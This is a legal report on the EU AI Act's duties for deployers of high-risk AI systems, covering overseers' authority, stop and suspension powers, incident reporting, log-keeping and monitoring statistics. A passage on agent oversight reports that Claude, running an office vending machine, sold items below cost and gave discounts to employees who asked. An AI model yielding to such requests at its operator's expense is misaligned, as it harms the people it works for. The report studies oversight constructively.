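# Deployer duties to monitor, suspend and report malfunctioning high-risk AI systems

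## Who must do what when a high-risk AI system is in use

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission proposed it in 2021, and the EU published the final text in July 2024. Its rules are stricter for systems that pose more risk, and the European Commission's *AI Act* page divides that risk into four levels. At the highest level, the Act bans nine practices, such as social scoring and emotion recognition in the workplace. Organisations may sell and use high-risk systems, which form the second level, but only under detailed conditions. Systems at the third level carry transparency duties, and the Act sets no rules for the many remaining systems.

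Most of the high-risk rules bind the companies that build the systems, but some bind the organisations that use them, such as hospitals, banks, employers and public agencies. These organisations must put competent people in charge of the system, watch how it runs, take it out of use if it becomes dangerous, and report serious harm. The first of these duties begin on 2 December 2027, so nobody has enforced them and no court has interpreted them yet.

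### What makes a system high-risk

A system can become high-risk through the product it belongs to or through the use it serves.

Under the product route in Article 6(1), an AI system is high-risk if it is a product covered by one of the EU product-safety laws listed in Annex I, or a safety component of such a product. In both cases, the product must also need a third-party conformity assessment (a check by an outside body). Examples include an AI component in a surgical robot and an AI controller that keeps a lift from moving while its doors are open. Since July 2026 the Act has made clear that a feature that serves only convenience or performance is not a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

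Under Article 6(2), an AI system can be high-risk because of how it is used. Annex III lists eight areas of use, including employment, education, essential services and law enforcement. Software that sorts job applicants' CVs and credit-scoring systems that banks use to decide who gets a loan are both covered. As an exception, a provider may conclude that its system poses no significant risk despite being in a listed area, but it must then document that assessment and register the system.

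Among the products listed in Annex I, the full high-risk rules apply only to those in Section A, which include medical devices, lifts and toys. Only a handful of the Act's articles apply to Section B, which includes aviation, and the article on deployers' duties is not one of them. The 2026 amendment, as reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), moved machinery from Section A to Section B. The Commission must now write AI requirements into the separate Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. These must mirror the Act's design requirements and the provider's duties on quality management, logs, monitoring and incident reports, but deployers' duties are not on the list. A factory that runs an AI-controlled press will therefore have to look to machinery and workplace law to learn when it must shut the press down. Some summaries blur the difference between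 the two sections, such as White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, which gives machinery and aviation equipment as examples of systems whose high-risk obligations start in August 2028.

### The people and bodies involved

Suppose a software company develops a CV-sorting tool and sells it under its own name, and a supermarket chain uses the tool to screen applicants. The software company is the provider. The chain is the deployer, which the Act defines as anyone who uses an AI system under their own authority, other than for private purposes. The chain must assign human oversight of the tool to particular people, perhaps a recruitment manager. The Act has no single word for these people, so this report calls them overseers. The recruiters who read the tool's rankings all day are frontline staff, and they may also be overseers.

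The market surveillance authority is the national body that enforces the Act and receives incident reports. The Commission's AI Office takes over this role for some systems, mainly those that a developer builds on its own general-purpose model and those inside very large online platforms. A deployer still answers to the national authority unless it is also the provider or belongs to the provider's corporate group.

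### The chain of duties in Article 26

Article 26 holds most of what a deployer must do. In the text on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, the duties that bear on a malfunctioning system form a chain of eight links. A deployer must:

1. take technical and organisational measures to ensure that it uses the system in accordance with the provider's instructions for use;
2. assign human oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support;
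3. ensure, so far as it controls the input data, that the data are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose;
4. monitor the system's operation on the basis of the instructions for use and, where relevant, pass information to the provider;
5. inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority, without undue delay, if it has reason to consider that the system may present a risk even when used as instructed;
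6. suspend use of the system in those same circumstances;
7. report any serious incident it identifies immediately, to the provider first and then to the importer or distributor and the authorities;
8. keep the logs that the system generates automatically, where it controls them, for at least six months.

All eight duties fall on the organisation, and the overseer appears only as someone it must appoint and equip. Article 26(3) also lets the deployer decide how to organise its own resources when carrying out the oversight measures the provider indicates. The article does not specify how many overseers there should be, how senior they should be, or how many other jobs they can have.

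The chain of duties also depends heavily on the instructions for use, which define correct use and are the basis for monitoring. If they are vague, the deployer will find it hard to know what to watch for.

Banks and other financial institutions satisfy the monitoring duty by following the internal governance rules that financial law already imposes on them. Police forces and other law-enforcement deployers need not hand over sensitive operational data when they inform or report. Article 26 also contains duties beyond monitoring, suspending and reporting. For example, employers must tell workers and their representatives before they use a high-risk system at the workplace, and deployers of Annex III systems must tell people when a system helps to make decisions about them.

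### Overriding, stopping and suspending

People say "stop the system" for three quite different acts, and the legal consequences differ.

An override applies to a single output. For example, a recruiter sees that the tool has ranked a well-qualified applicant last and invites her to interview anyway. The tool stays in use, and whatever fault caused the bad ranking continues to affect other applicants.

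Under Article 14, which governs how providers design systems for human oversight, the overseer must be able to use a stop function to halt the system in a safe state. The safe state matters most when software controls physical equipment. A surgical robot that lost power in the middle of a cut, for example, could injure the patient. After the system has been stopped, a colleague can still switch it back on later unless somebody decides that it should stay off.

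Suspension is the deployer's decision to take the system out of use until someone has dealt with the risk. It may not require a stop button. The supermarket chain, for example, can withdraw its recruiters' log-ins and go back to reading CVs by hand. Where Article 26 requires suspension, the deployer must also inform the provider and the authority. Overriding an output or pressing the stop button does not by itself create this duty. Article 26 does not specify who in the organisation decides to suspend, so an overseer may be able to reject an output and halt a machine but still need a manager's approval to keep the system off.

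### When the duties begin

Article 26 applies from 2 December 2027 to systems in the Annex III areas and from 2 August 2028 to systems in Annex I products. The original dates were 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027, but Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed both when it entered into force on 27 July 2026.

The lawmakers' stated reason was that member states had been slow to set up their authorities and the technical standards did not exist. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note last updated in October 2026, traces the delay in the standards. The Commission asked the European standards bodies for standards on high-risk systems in May 2023. The bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on providers' quality management, and were still working on the rest.

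The duties will take effect more slowly than the two new dates suggest, because of a rule for older systems. Under Article 111(2), if a system was on the market before the relevant date, the Act covers its operators, including deployers, only once the design changes significantly. Recital 39 of the amendment extends this exemption to a whole type and model, so if the provider lawfully sold one unit in time, later units of the same design are exempt too. On that reading, a bank that installs a credit-scoring system in 2029 could owe nothing under Article 26, provided the vendor first sold that model in November 2027 and has not significantly changed it since. Much will depend on what counts as a significant change, since vendors revise software often. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design has not changed.

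Since February 2025, a related duty in Article 4 has required deployers to attend to their staff's AI literacy, roughly their understanding of the systems they work with. The 2026 amendment softened this duty. Deployers must now take measures to help staff develop that literacy, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a given level. Article 26 will set a stricter requirement for overseers, who must actually have the necessary competence.

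### Incident reporting: formally in force, with little to apply to

Article 73, which requires providers to report serious incidents to the authorities, seems to have applied since 2 August 2026. Because of the amendment, the deployer duties that support this reporting do not yet apply.

Article 113 sets the dates. In the consolidated text in EdLaw's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, the whole Act applies from 2 August 2026, with listed exceptions. The exception for high-risk systems covers Sections 1, 2 and 3 of Chapter III. Article 26 is in Section 3, so it is deferred. Article 73 is in Chapter IX, on monitoring after sale, and no exception mentions it. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 73* page accordingly still shows 2 August 2026. Lawyers' readings of the amendment support this. White & Case describe the deferral as limited to Chapter III, and Steptoe's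 *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* adds that obligations the amendment does not address keep their original dates.

The better view is that Article 73 is in force but does not yet apply to any system, so providers do not have to file reports under it today. The article covers "high-risk AI systems", and no system has that legal status until Article 6 applies. Article 6 sets the rule for what counts as high-risk, and it is in Section 1 of Chapter III, which the amendment deferred. Even if Annex III described the systems well enough without Article 6, Article 111(2) would be a further obstacle. Any system on sale in December 2026 will have reached the market before the high-risk rules apply, and the Act, read literally, does not apply to its operators unless its design changes significantly after that date.

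If a CV-sorting tool or a diagnostic system causes serious harm in early 2027, Article 26 does not yet require the deployer to tell the provider or the authority, and the provider very probably has no enforceable duty under Article 73 either. Reporting duties in other laws, such as those on medical devices, still apply. A cautious provider may still choose to report, since the amendment does not expressly postpone Article 73.

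### Which guidelines exist

Deployers will look to the Commission's guidelines for the detail that Article 26 leaves out, but as of early December 2026 the guidelines they need most are missing.

The final texts cover other parts of the Act. The Commission has issued guidelines on the banned practices and on what counts as an AI system, and in July 2026 it published its *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems*, which explain Article 50.

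Three relevant documents are in draft:

- On classification, the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) appeared on 19 May, more than three months after the original due date of 2 February. Comments closed on 23 June and, according to IAPP's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*, it was unclear when a final version would come. None has followed.
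- On serious incidents, the Commission opened a consultation in September 2025 with the notice European Commission's *AI Act* (2025). Article 73 itself had set 2 August 2025 as the deadline for this guidance. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents* expected the final text to apply from 2 August 2026, but that date passed with only the draft available.
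- On fundamental rights impact assessments, which certain deployers of Annex III systems must carry out before first use, a draft template is open for comment until 15 January 2027, as Uuk reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026).

The Commission's programme for 2026, which the European Office of Cyprus reproduced in *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*, promised guidelines on the practical application of the obligations for providers and deployers, and a separate set on the high-risk requirements. No draft of either is public. The July 2026 amendment added Article 26 to the subjects on which the Commission must issue guidelines. It set a deadline of 1 August 2027 for guidelines on the overlap with product-safety law, but none for those on Article 26.

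## What authority the overseer has

Until the Commission publishes its guidelines on Article 26, deployers must work out an overseer's powers from the Act itself. Article 14, which binds the provider, lists what the overseer must be able to do with the system, while Article 26(2), which binds the deployer, describes the kind of person to appoint. Neither states whether the overseer may stop the system without asking anyone. Together, they probably require that an overseer can halt it in time to prevent harm, though management may still decide how long it stays off.

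### Five things an overseer must be able to do

Article 14(1) requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Paragraph 4, as published on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, lists five abilities that the provider must give the overseer, "as appropriate and proportionate".

Under point (a), the overseer must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, and to monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance. For a CV-sorting tool, the provider might publish error rates for different kinds of applicant and build a screen that shows when the rankings shift from week to week. The overseer needs enough knowledge of hiring to recognise a strange result and enough time to check the screen.

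Point (b) concerns automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. The tool can help counter this, for example by asking recruiters to record their own view of an applicant before it shows the ranking. But point (b) covers only awareness of the bias, so a recruiter who understands the bias and still accepts every ranking has arguably received everything it guarantees. Only experiments can show whether awareness changes what people do.

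Point (c) is about interpreting the output correctly. If the tool gives an applicant 72 out of 100, the score could be a predicted chance of doing well in the job, a measure of similarity to past recruits, or a position relative to the other applicants. The provider has to explain which meaning applies in terms a recruiter can follow, and the recruiter has to have learnt it.

Under point (d), the overseer must be able, "in any particular situation", to leave the system unused or to disregard, override or reverse its output. If the tool emails rejections as soon as it ranks the applicants, the recruiter has no chance to override the ranking first, so the provider would need to build in a delay or a way to reopen cases. The recruiter also needs some freedom from pressure, because someone who must defend every departure from the ranking to a manager may soon stop departing from it.

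Point (e) covers the stop function, which can be a button "or a similar procedure" that halts the system in a safe state. The safe state matters for office software as well as for machines. If someone stops the CV tool halfway through a batch, a safe state would presumably keep the unranked applications for a person to read rather than leave them rejected by default. The overseer must know where the control is and what happens when it is used.

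The overseer also needs the deployer's permission to use these controls, including at busy times. Article 14 does not cover this permission because it is a rule about product design. A provider can comply with it by building oversight measures into the system, identifying measures for the deployer to carry out, or both.

### Two people must confirm a biometric match

Article 14(5) adds a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, or recognising people at a distance by comparing features such as their faces with a database. The provider's oversight measures must ensure that the deployer does not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. If a stadium's cameras matched a visitor to a list of banned fans, the stewards could not turn that visitor away after only one operator had confirmed the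 match.

This is the only situation in which Article 14 requires human agreement before anyone acts on an output. Either checker can block the output by declining to confirm it, whereas elsewhere an output can take effect unless somebody intervenes. This power covers only one match at a time, and the rule gives the checkers no additional right to switch off the cameras.

The two-person rule does not apply to systems used for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. A country could therefore release its police from the rule, although they are among the most likely users of such systems. Even then, under Article 26(10), police may not take a decision that adversely affects someone's legal position solely because a system identified that person after the event, for example from recorded footage.

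### Whom the deployer must appoint

Article 26(2) requires deployers to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The Act does not define these words, but its recital on human oversight, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, suggests that "necessary" means the competence, training and authority overseers need "to carry out that role". Recitals are not binding on their own, but courts use them to interpret the articles. The role presumably consists of the five abilities in Article 14(4), so an employer can check whether an overseer has enough competence, training, authority and support to exercise each one.

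Article 26(2) requires the overseer to have both competence and training, so a course certificate alone is not enough. A recruiter with twenty years' experience may judge applicants very well without knowing what the tool's score measures, while a new graduate may have finished the vendor's course and be unable to tell a good application from a bad one.

Authority most naturally means that the overseer's decision takes effect in the organisation. A recruiter who can reinstate applicants has little authority if a manager routinely reverses those decisions to keep to the tool's ranking. Authority need not imply seniority. A junior employee with a clear written power to halt the tool has more of the relevant authority than a director who would have to consult a committee first.

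Support is the vaguest of the four things Article 26(2) requires overseers to have. It plausibly includes time, technical help and cover for their other work, since nobody can monitor a system while doing another full-time job. It arguably also includes management's backing when an overseer stops a system and turns out to be wrong, but the provision does not expressly protect overseers from dismissal.

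Article 26(3) leaves a deployer free to organise its own resources, but in the text published by the European Commission, that freedom is "for the purpose of implementing the human oversight measures indicated by the provider". A deployer can choose the people, the shifts and the reporting lines, but it cannot leave out a measure or give overseers as much or as little power as it likes.

The provider has more influence over the overseer's authority than Article 14 suggests, because Article 26(1) obliges the deployer to follow the instructions for use. If the instructions require that the overseer be able to halt the system without prior approval, the deployer has to arrange that. If they require only "appropriate human oversight", the deployer must decide how much authority is necessary. Many providers may prefer the vaguer wording because they know their product but rarely know who reports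 to whom in a customer's office.

### AI literacy for the rest of the staff

Article 26(2) covers only the overseers the deployer appoints. Recruiters who use the rankings every day but are not overseers are covered by Article 4, the AI literacy duty, which already applies and is not limited to high-risk systems. It also covers contractors and others who operate a system on the organisation's behalf.

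Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) describes how the 2026 amendment softened the AI literacy duty. The old text required organisations to take measures to ensure, "to their best extent", a sufficient level of AI literacy. Organisations must still take account of what staff already know, the context of use and the people the system affects. The Commission must now publish practical examples of how to comply.

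Organisations do not need standardised courses, outside certificates or an AI officer, according to the *AI literacy* page of Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur. The regulator still recommends keeping records of training, because a lack of AI literacy can count as a breach of the duty of care, particularly if it leads to harm. It suggests teaching in stages, starting with a basic understanding of AI, then covering the technology and risks of the systems in use, and then training people for specific roles.

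A general introduction to chatbots might help an employer comply with Article 4, but it would be little evidence that someone can oversee a credit-scoring system. Article 4 also doesn't give anyone power over a system, so a recruiter who learns to recognise a malfunction still has to find someone who can act on it.

### Can an employer make the overseer ask first?

Suppose the supermarket chain lets its recruitment manager override any ranking, but requires the personnel director's approval before anyone stops the tool. The chain could defend this rule by pointing to its freedom to organise its own resources. It could add that Article 14(4)(e) binds the software company, which did supply a stop button. It could also argue that it has divided the oversight between two people, since Article 26(2) refers to "natural persons" in the plural.

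Article 26(2), unlike Article 14, binds the deployer, and it requires the overseer to have whatever authority the role needs. The recital describes the role as including decisions on whether to intervene or "stop the system if it does not perform as intended", so an overseer who has no say over stopping the system lacks part of that role. The deployer's organisational freedom is a weak argument for withholding that say, because the freedom serves to carry out the oversight measures, which normally include the stop function.

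A better argument is that the recruitment manager and the director share the oversight, but whether it succeeds depends on the facts. If the director is also an appointed overseer, understands the tool and can be reached whenever it runs, the two of them together can do everything Article 14(4) lists, and the arrangement probably complies. If the director has never used the tool and cannot be reached at weekends, when the tool is still rejecting applicants, nobody on duty has both the knowledge and the power to stop it. That arrangement probably breaches Article 26(2), however good the recruitment manager is.

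The authority an overseer needs also depends on how quickly the system can cause harm, because Article 14 requires oversight to aim at preventing or minimising risk, through measures that match the system's risks and autonomy. Waiting an hour to stop a CV-screening tool may do little damage if recruiters hold back their decisions in the meantime. But a surgeon who had to telephone a manager before halting a robot could not prevent an injury, and a hospital would find it very hard to defend a rule requiring that call.

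Article 26(5) places the duty to suspend use of the system on the deployer as an organisation rather than on the overseer, so the deployer can reserve that decision for its director. The safest arrangement lets the overseer halt the system at once and leaves management to decide whether to restart it. A deployer could write this into its procedures. Unions could also negotiate for it, since Article 2(11) allows collective agreements that are more favourable to workers.

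An employer that alters the software to remove the stop button also risks taking on a provider's obligations. In its draft classification guidelines, the European Commission reminds deployers that this can happen if they substantially modify a high-risk system. The definition covers unplanned changes that affect compliance with the design requirements, including Article 14. If the vendor offers a setting that limits the button to managers, the vendor has presumably planned for that change, and the deployer's problem is again whether its overseers have enough authority.

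No court has ruled on any of these arrangements. Even final guidelines would not settle the matter, because only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively, as the Commission acknowledges in its draft.

### Putting the arrangements in writing

Under Article 27, public bodies, and private companies that provide public services, must carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment unless the system is for critical infrastructure. So must anyone who uses AI to assess people's creditworthiness, or to assess risk and set prices in life and health insurance. The supermarket chain is therefore exempt, while a public hospital that used the same CV tool to recruit nurses would have to do an assessment.

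The assessment describes how the deployer will use the system, for how long and how often, who is likely to be affected and what harm they might suffer. Point (e) requires a description of how the deployer will implement human oversight, in line with the instructions for use. Point (f) covers what the deployer will do if the risks materialise, including its arrangements for internal governance and complaints. The deployer must send the results to the market surveillance authority and update the information when it changes.

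The AI Office has drafted a template for the fundamental rights impact assessment with help from the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights. The European Commission explained in *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment* on 16 November 2026 that the template's questions follow the structure of Article 27(1) and come with an explanatory notice. The template therefore covers oversight and the response to harm. Deployers will have to use it once it is final. The AI Office invited deployers to volunteer by 4 December to try the draft on one of their own systems.

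A useful answer under points (e) and (f) would name the post that can halt the system, whom staff should call, and who covers for that person at night. Article 27 does not expressly require this much detail, nor does it require the authority to approve the arrangements before use begins. A deployer may also refer to its data protection impact assessment for matters already covered there. After an accident, the authority could still compare the deployer's answers with its actual practice, for example if a hospital wrote that its overseers could stop the tool when they in fact needed a director's consent.

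Countries may be able to require more of deployers. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU's AI Act*, a journal article on public-sector deployers, argues that Article 27 sets only a minimum, whereas the EU has fully harmonised the provider's obligations. On that view, a national authority could require public bodies to state who may stop a system, but it could not require the provider to build a different stop button.

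### Is the role too thin?

Critics doubt that these provisions give the overseer a real job. In the opinion piece *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop*, McClune (2026) complains that nobody specifies who the overseer is or how the requirement will be enforced. The complaint about enforcement goes too far, since the Act makes the market surveillance authorities responsible for it. The complaint about identity is fairer, because although the deployer must choose someone, the Act does not expressly give that person the power to make the final decision.

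Other critics think the role fits badly with newer systems such as AI agents, which pursue a goal through many steps with little supervision. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that the Act's approach to oversight looks ill-suited to systems designed to work largely without humans. It describes an experiment in which Anthropic's model Claude ran an office vending machine. Claude sold metal cubes below cost, gave steep discounts to employees who asked for them, and ended the month at a loss. An overseer could have reversed any one of those sales, but the power to override single outputs is a poor tool for correcting a pattern of bad decisions. A vending machine is not a high-risk system, and the paper notes that many agents may not be either, but an agent that screened job applicants could fail in the same way.

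The opposing reading rests on the word "effectively" in Article 14(1). If people must be able to oversee a system effectively, and the measures must match its autonomy, then a provider cannot satisfy the Act with a button that nobody can use in time. A more autonomous system would need stronger or different controls. The text supports this reading well for providers, but less well for deployers, because Article 26(2) requires "necessary" authority and does not mention effective oversight. One has to infer that an overseer without enough power to make oversight work lacks the necessary authority. The inference is sound, but a clear sentence in the Commission's guidelines would serve deployers better.

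Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, suggest how to make oversight of agents more than a formal appointment. Their example is an agent that handles dozens of emails an hour for the head of a research group. If she approved every action, she would lose the benefit of the agent, and if she only reviewed the overall pattern later, she would often be too late. They propose that, before the agent starts, she set rules, limits and conditions for handing a case back to her. She would then inspect the agent's records and revise the rules. They consider this arguably compatible with Article 14.

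The proposal would extend the overseer's authority from stopping an agent to also setting its limits. In many organisations, the IT department or an outside supplier would write those limits, and the employee who watches the agent would have no say in them. If a deployer appointed only that employee as overseer, the overseer could stop the agent but not change the rules that made it go wrong.

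## How a deployer finds out that a system is malfunctioning

An overseer can use a stop button only after someone notices a fault. Article 26(5) requires the deployer to monitor the system "on the basis of the instructions for use". Some faults are obvious from a single output. Others emerge only when someone compares hundreds of outputs with what later happened, and few overseers see that many cases on their own.

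### What the provider must tell the deployer

Article 13 sets the minimum content of the instructions for use. The text on the European Commission's *Article 13* page requires the provider to state the system's purpose, the accuracy the deployer can expect and how the provider measured it. The provider must also describe foreseeable circumstances that could lower that accuracy or create risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. The instructions must cover maintenance and, where relevant, how to collect, store and interpret the logs.

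For monitoring, the accuracy figure matters most, because the deployer can compare its own results with it. But the provider measured it on test data, and a hospital's patients may differ from the people in that data. The provider has to report performance for particular groups only "when appropriate". Article 13 also does not require the provider to state how far accuracy may fall before the deployer should worry, so many deployers will have to choose that threshold themselves.

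### What the system records, and for how long

High-risk systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, the logs must capture events relevant to identifying situations in which the system may present a risk or has substantially changed, and to monitoring by the provider and the deployer.

The Act specifies what logs must contain only for remote biometric identification systems. Those logs must record when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, what input produced a match and who verified the result. For a CV-sorting tool, the provider decides which events are relevant. A log of every applicant's score and the software version that produced it would let the supermarket chain look for changes over time, whereas a log of crashes and log-ins would be of little help.

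Deployers must keep logs for at least six months, but only logs under their control. If the tool runs on the vendor's servers, the vendor may control the logs, and the deployer would be wise to secure access in its contract. The European Commission's text of Article 26(6) requires a period "appropriate to the intended purpose", which for some systems should be much longer than six months. For example, a borrower may default eighteen months after a bank grants a loan, and if the bank has already deleted the log, it cannot check the score against the outcome. However, data protection law limits how long organisations may keep personal data.

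### What the deployer passes to the provider

Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse data on how their systems perform after sale. These data may come from deployers or other sources. Article 26(5) requires deployers to inform the provider "where relevant". Neither article specifies what a deployer must send or how often. The European Commission must adopt guidance and a template for the provider's monitoring plan by 2 September 2027, three months before the first deployer duties begin.

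Until then, contracts will have to fill the gap. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act*, a compliance framework for hospitals and their suppliers, recommends dividing the monitoring tasks explicitly when a hospital buys a system. Its list of things to monitor includes changes in the input data, error rates, results for different patient groups and how often doctors override the algorithm. A vendor may be able to track the inputs remotely, but it usually depends on the hospital to learn that a patient turned out to have cancer.

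The exchange can also help the deployer. A provider that receives results from forty hospitals may notice a fault too rare for one hospital to detect, as long as the hospitals report their results in comparable form.

### The rule for banks

Banks can satisfy the monitoring duty by following their existing governance rules, and they keep the logs with their other regulatory records. Read literally, this rule applies to a bank whatever its system does, so it covers a CV-sorting tool as well as a credit-scoring model, although financial supervisors have probably given far more thought to credit scoring.

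The exemption covers only "the monitoring obligation". The duties to suspend a dangerous system and report serious incidents appear separately in the same paragraph, so a bank that complies with its governance rules must still act on a fault it finds.

### Faults in one case and faults across many

Suppose the CV tool ranks a blank application first. Any recruiter who opens the file can see the mistake, override the ranking and tell someone, though people may not reliably catch even visible errors.

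If a hiring tool rejects 30% of women and 20% of men with similar experience, each rejection may still look defensible, because every applicant has some weakness. The pattern appears only when somebody compares the rejection rates. Drift, a gradual change in a system's inputs or performance, is hard to see for the same reason. A model trained on images from one kind of scanner may become slightly less accurate when the hospital buys another kind, without producing any obviously wrong result.

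Checking for bias can require data that the deployer would not normally hold. An employer cannot compare rejection rates by ethnicity, for example, without knowing or estimating applicants' ethnicity. The 2026 amendment, in the text on the Council of the European Union's document site, lets deployers process such sensitive data when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct certain harmful biases and other data would not be enough. It expressly creates no duty to look for bias. The deployer must not share the data with other parties and must delete them once it has corrected the bias. The chain could therefore tell the vendor that it had found a gap, but could not send the sensitive records behind the finding.

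The Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, monitors for both sorts of fault. Cook, Klug and colleagues (2026) describe in *State of the AI* how its radiology department monitors 17 algorithms that together run more than 10,000 times a week. Every day, software emails technicians about crashes and similar failures, and staff file tickets when they see a bad output. Every week, the team uses control charts, which plot a figure over time against its normal range, and checks for changes such as a new scanner model.

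The weekly checks revealed that two algorithms had stopped running. Neither fault had produced a wrong output that a radiologist could have spotted. In one case, the description attached to a type of scan had changed, so the routing software no longer recognised those scans. In the other, a change to the technical infrastructure had cut off the algorithm's supply of data, and the clinic retired the algorithm because it already had an alternative.

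But run counts cannot show whether the results are right. For three algorithms that outline organs or other structures, the clinic saves staff's corrected outlines, so it can measure how far off the software was. For nine of the 17, staff review the output, but the software does not formally record their verdict. Because Mayo built these algorithms itself, its team has far more insight into them than a hospital has into a product it bought. Even so, the team began monitoring in earnest only in 2024, five years after it was set up.

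### How many cases it takes to notice

A short calculation shows why counting matters. Imagine software that reads scans and, according to its instructions for use, overlooks an abnormality in 2% of them. After a change of scanner, the miss rate doubles to 4%. The number of scans needed to detect this is approximately:

n = [ ( z₁ √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + z₂ √(p₁(1 − p₁)) ) / (p₁ − p₀) ]²

Here p₀ is the expected miss rate (0.02) and p₁ is the new one (0.04). The value z₁ = 1.645 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% in a one-sided test, meaning a test that looks only for a worsening. The value z₂ = 0.842 gives an 80% chance of detecting the change if it is real. With these numbers:

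n = [ (1.645 × 0.140 + 0.842 × 0.196) / 0.02 ]² ≈ 390

Among 390 scans, the hospital would expect about 8 misses if nothing had changed and about 16 if the miss rate had doubled. It would raise the alarm at around 13 misses.

An employee who handles 30 scans a week needs 13 weeks to see as many as a site that handles 600 a week sees in less than one. Over ten weeks, the employee would encounter about six misses if the system was working properly and about twelve if it was faulty. Few people would notice that difference without keeping a tally, and some who thought they had noticed it would be wrong.

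The employee also has to learn the outcome of each of the 390 scans, but an overlooked tumour may come to light months later, perhaps at another hospital. Frontline staff therefore need their employer to pool data across colleagues and sites and to tell them how their cases turned out. Both plausibly belong to the "necessary support" that Article 26(2) requires for overseers.

Real monitoring is often harder than this example:

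- If the fault affects only a group that accounts for a tenth of the scans, the hospital needs 390 scans from that group, or 3,900 in all. The busy site then needs six and a half weeks, and the lone employee two and a half years.
- If the instructions give no usable miss rate, the hospital has to estimate one from its own records. Comparing two periods takes about 900 scans from before the change and another 900 from after it.
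- If the site repeats the test on a fresh batch every week, it should expect two or three false alarms a year. A stricter threshold would reduce these but would take more cases to detect a real fault.

The supermarket chain can see how well its recruits perform, but not how well the applicants it rejected would have performed, so a CV tool that wrongly rejects good applicants could look accurate for years. The chain could check for this by interviewing a small random sample of low-ranked applicants and seeing how many its recruiters would have hired.

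### How far hospitals monitor in practice

Surveys of American hospitals, to which the AI Act does not generally apply, give some idea of how much organisations monitor AI systems when the Act does not require it. In January 2025, Paige Nong of the University of Minnesota and colleagues published an analysis of 2,425 hospitals in the journal *Health Affairs*. McDill (2025) reports in *New study analyzes hospitals' use of AI-assisted predictive tools* that 65% used predictive models, 61% had evaluated them for accuracy and 44% for bias. The evaluation figures concern local testing, and Healthcare Dive describes the accuracy testing as using the health system's own data. Better-funded hospitals and those that built their own models were more likely to test.

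The figures probably understate how many hospitals did any testing. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) analysed the same 2023 survey along with the next year's. Among hospitals that used predictive AI in 2023, 63% had tested all or most of their models for accuracy and 44% for bias, close to the *Health Affairs* results. The shares rise to 80% and 73% when hospitals that had tested only some of their models are included.

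The 2024 survey was the first to ask about monitoring after launch:

| Hospitals using predictive AI, 2024 | All or most models | At least some models | Answered "don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tested for accuracy | 71% | 82% | 15% |
| Tested for bias | 57% | 74% | 21% |
| Evaluated or monitored after launch | 58% | 79% | 18% |

The last column is perhaps the most worrying, because the survey went to the person at each hospital who knew most about its IT, and nearly one in five of them could not say whether anyone checked the models after launch. The other columns may overstate how much hospitals monitor their models, since only about half of those invited replied and a single review after launch could count the same as Mayo's weekly charts.

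Newer figures show that hospitals' use of AI is spreading quickly, but they do not update the monitoring rates. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, found that 81% of hospitals used some form of AI in 2025. Of those hospitals, 88% had at least one tool from an outside developer other than their health-records supplier. Most hospitals therefore depend on other companies for the kind of information that Article 13 would require.

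Evidence from public failures supports the same conclusion but is weaker. *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz, 2026) examined 480 incidents from a public database and found that internal monitoring had detected only 24 of them, or 5%. Journalists, users, researchers, regulators and court cases had exposed the rest. But a fault that an organisation catches early may never make the news, so organisations probably find many more faults internally than the database suggests.

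### Why a log may not show whether oversight worked

After an accident, an authority may want to know whether a person could have prevented it, but the system's log may not show this. For example, the CV tool's log might show that a rejection email was sent at 14:05, while a recruiter was logged in. The log could be the same whether the recruiter had ten minutes to cancel the email and the power to do so, or the email went out as soon as the tool produced its ranking.

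In *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, Janssen (2026) proposes a general test for whether a record can establish a legal fact. The record must identify events in legally relevant terms and capture the relationship on which the fact depends. To show that a human could intervene, for example, it must establish who had authority at the moment of decision and how long they had to use it. A basic log of actions, times and permissions contains neither, and making it tamper-proof does not add the missing information.

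Janssen presents these as necessary conditions and accepts that a record meeting them could still be incomplete or false. The report also proposes an experiment in which three expert panels would judge the same cases from increasingly rich records, but it gives no results. The argument that the basic log is inadequate does not depend on those results, which would show how much the richer records help in practice.

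It is less clear whether the Act requires richer logs. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that ordinary system logs fall short of Article 12 where people and AI work together on high-risk tasks. It proposes recording when authority passes from one party to another, when a person checks the work and who is responsible for the final decision. Janssen does not read Article 12 as requiring this and relies more on Article 14. That reading fits the text better, because remote biometric identification systems are the only ones whose logs must identify the people who verify results, which suggests that the lawmakers left the matter open for other systems.

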